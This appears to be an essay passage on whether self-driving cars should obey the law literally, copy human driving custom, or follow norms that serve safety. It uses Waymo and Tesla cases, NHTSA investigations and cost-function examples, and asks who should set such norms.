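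David Margines, also of Waymo, argues that assertive drivers are more predictable. He told SFist (2025) that driving more like humans had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. According to Bindley, Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers. That figure includes the earlier, more cautious driving, so it can't show what assertiveness contributed. Comparing crashes on the same streets before and after the change would be more informative.

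Exceptions also depend on recognizing why a vehicle has stopped. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymos that drove around stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the affected fleet at about 2,000 vehicles, and EVMagz reported that Waymo would file a voluntary software recall over its cars' behavior near school buses. An exception for "a stopped vehicle ahead" would be too broad because it would cover both delivery trucks and school buses. Driving around either is a similar maneuver, but children may be crossing in front of the bus, and the rule exists to make drivers wait for them. The similarity doesn't show that the assertive programming caused the school bus incidents.

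### Law, custom or purpose

One position is that a car should always obey the written law. Legislators adopt laws in public, other road users know them, and courts can check whether a car complied. When a company grants itself exceptions, its customers save time while other people bear part of the risk. Each exception also applies to a whole fleet, so the software can repeat a mistake that a human driver might make only once. NHTSA considered the red-light problem potentially repeatable because several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland.

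In a cost function, this position gives every law a violation budget of zero. As the delivery truck shows, two such budgets can conflict, and a law that requires a reasonable speed doesn't specify a number to enforce. Even strict obedience therefore requires someone to interpret the laws and rank them. A better version of this position, it seems to me, would have the car follow the interpretations and priorities set by a legislature or regulator rather than obey every sentence literally.

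Another position is that a car should drive as a competent human would. People predict what a car will do from what other cars usually do, so a car that follows a different custom can surprise them even when it is obeying the law. Suppose traffic in the next lane moves at 115 km/h where the limit is 100, with 15 vehicles per kilometer of lane. A car that keeps to the limit will be passed by 225 vehicles an hour. If it matches their speed, none will pass it, but it will have 32% more kinetic energy if it crashes at that speed. Which effect matters more is an empirical question that can't be settled by knowing what drivers usually do.

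An engineer who takes this position would infer the costs from selected drivers. Selecting them is difficult, because a driver can be good at avoiding crashes and still follow trucks too closely. If "competent" means obeying the law, this position is the same as the first. If it means rarely crashing, the car may learn to roll through stop signs, because people can do so thousands of times without a collision.

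The remaining position is that a car should follow a norm only where it serves safety or cooperation. This explains why drivers accept some violations more readily than others. Crossing the line to pass a delivery truck helps the people stuck behind the car, provided that the opposite lane is clear. Tesla's rolling stop worked only when the software detected nobody moving nearby, so it could help any cars behind, but almost all of the benefit went to the people in the car.

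| Practice | Obey the law | Drive as a competent human would | Follow norms that serve safety or cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra room behind a truck | Allowed | Copy the selected drivers | Leave the room |
| Slowing in heavy traffic | Required, without a number | Copy the selected drivers | Slow down |
| Crossing a double line to pass a stopped delivery truck | Depends on which rule has priority | Cross when clear | Cross when clear |
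| Rolling through an empty all-way stop | Stop | Often roll | Stop, unless evidence shows that rolling is as safe |
| Speeding with the flow on a highway | Keep to the limit | Keep up | Depends on the crash data |
| Speeding in an active school zone | Keep to the limit | Keep to the limit, if the drivers are well chosen | Keep to the limit |

This position fits most people's judgments best, but it is the easiest to abuse. Almost any time-saving maneuver can be described as helping traffic flow, and the company that wants the exception usually has the data needed to judge it. An engineer would need separate costs for risk, for obstructing others, and for breaking the law, and benefits to other people could outweigh the last of these. The passenger's own time should not count toward that exception, because the car would then roll past stop signs again to save 1.25 seconds.

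### Who should set the norm?

One option is to let passengers choose, and Tesla's profiles already let drivers choose among bundles of norms. CarExpert reported that the Assertive profile, which allowed rolling stops, also kept a closer gap to the car ahead and changed lanes more often, so a driver who wanted more lane changes also got the shorter gap. In *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025), an unverified complaint on vindecoder.site, a Tesla owner objected that a newer version no longer let drivers cap how far the car could exceed the speed limit.

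If passengers set the cost function, they would mostly be choosing the weight on delay, and those in a hurry would choose a high one. This is reasonable for settings that affect only them, such as how gently the car accelerates, but not for a gap that determines how hard the car would hit somebody else. Passengers could still choose to leave more room than the minimum, since that would reduce the risk to others.

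Other road users bear much of the risk, but they don't buy the car or choose its settings. Designers could use their ratings to set the costs of startling a pedestrian, blocking a street or cutting into a queue. But their views can be mixed. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she rolls through stops herself when it is safe, and that she doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street. Yet she doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. A cost learned from her driving would allow rolling stops, but one learned from her opinion of self-driving cars might not.

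Manufacturers know most about what their cars can detect and how quickly the cars can stop. If the choice were left to manufacturers, they would probably use weights that balance crashes, complaints and journey times, then adjust them with each update. Outsiders may be unable to check those choices. In June 2025, Tesla told NHTSA that its answers to questions about the safety of its Robotaxis in Texas were confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

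Regulators can represent everyone on the road, but in these cases NHTSA acted only after the software was in use. Tesla agreed to remove rolling stops almost 15 months after making them available. The recall in effect set the budget for rolling stops to zero, but it did not establish what evidence would have justified a larger one.

Fines would put a price on violations instead of banning them. When Bindley wrote, California police could not cite a car without a driver, though the law was about to change. Suppose a company pays $200 per violation, police catch one in a hundred, and the company values a passenger's time at $20 an hour. The expected fine is $2 per violation, equal to the value of six minutes of the passenger's time. The car would stop at every stop sign and wait two minutes for a delivery, but cross the line to avoid waiting 40 minutes behind a broken-down van.

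Penalizing each violation by its expected fine works surprisingly well, but only at a certain level of enforcement. If police caught one violation in ten thousand, the expected fine would equal 3.6 seconds of delay. Driving at 30 mph instead of 20 through a 400 m school zone saves 15 seconds, so the car would speed. If the car's own records made detection certain, the fine would equal ten hours of delay, and the car would wait for a tow truck rather than break the law to get around a stalled vehicle. Legislators who set fines for human drivers presumably expected police to miss most violations, so the same fines could produce very different behavior in a car that reports its own violations.

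A better arrangement would let manufacturers propose exceptions but require public approval before they use them. Tesla's seven conditions were specific enough to be proposed this way. A regulator could have asked for the number of rolling stops, tested how often the software missed cyclists, and invited comments from people who walk and cycle through those intersections. For crossing a double line behind a stopped truck, the evidence would probably support an exception, and every manufacturer could then use the same one. Other drivers would then know what to expect, which they can't if each company changes its own version overnight.
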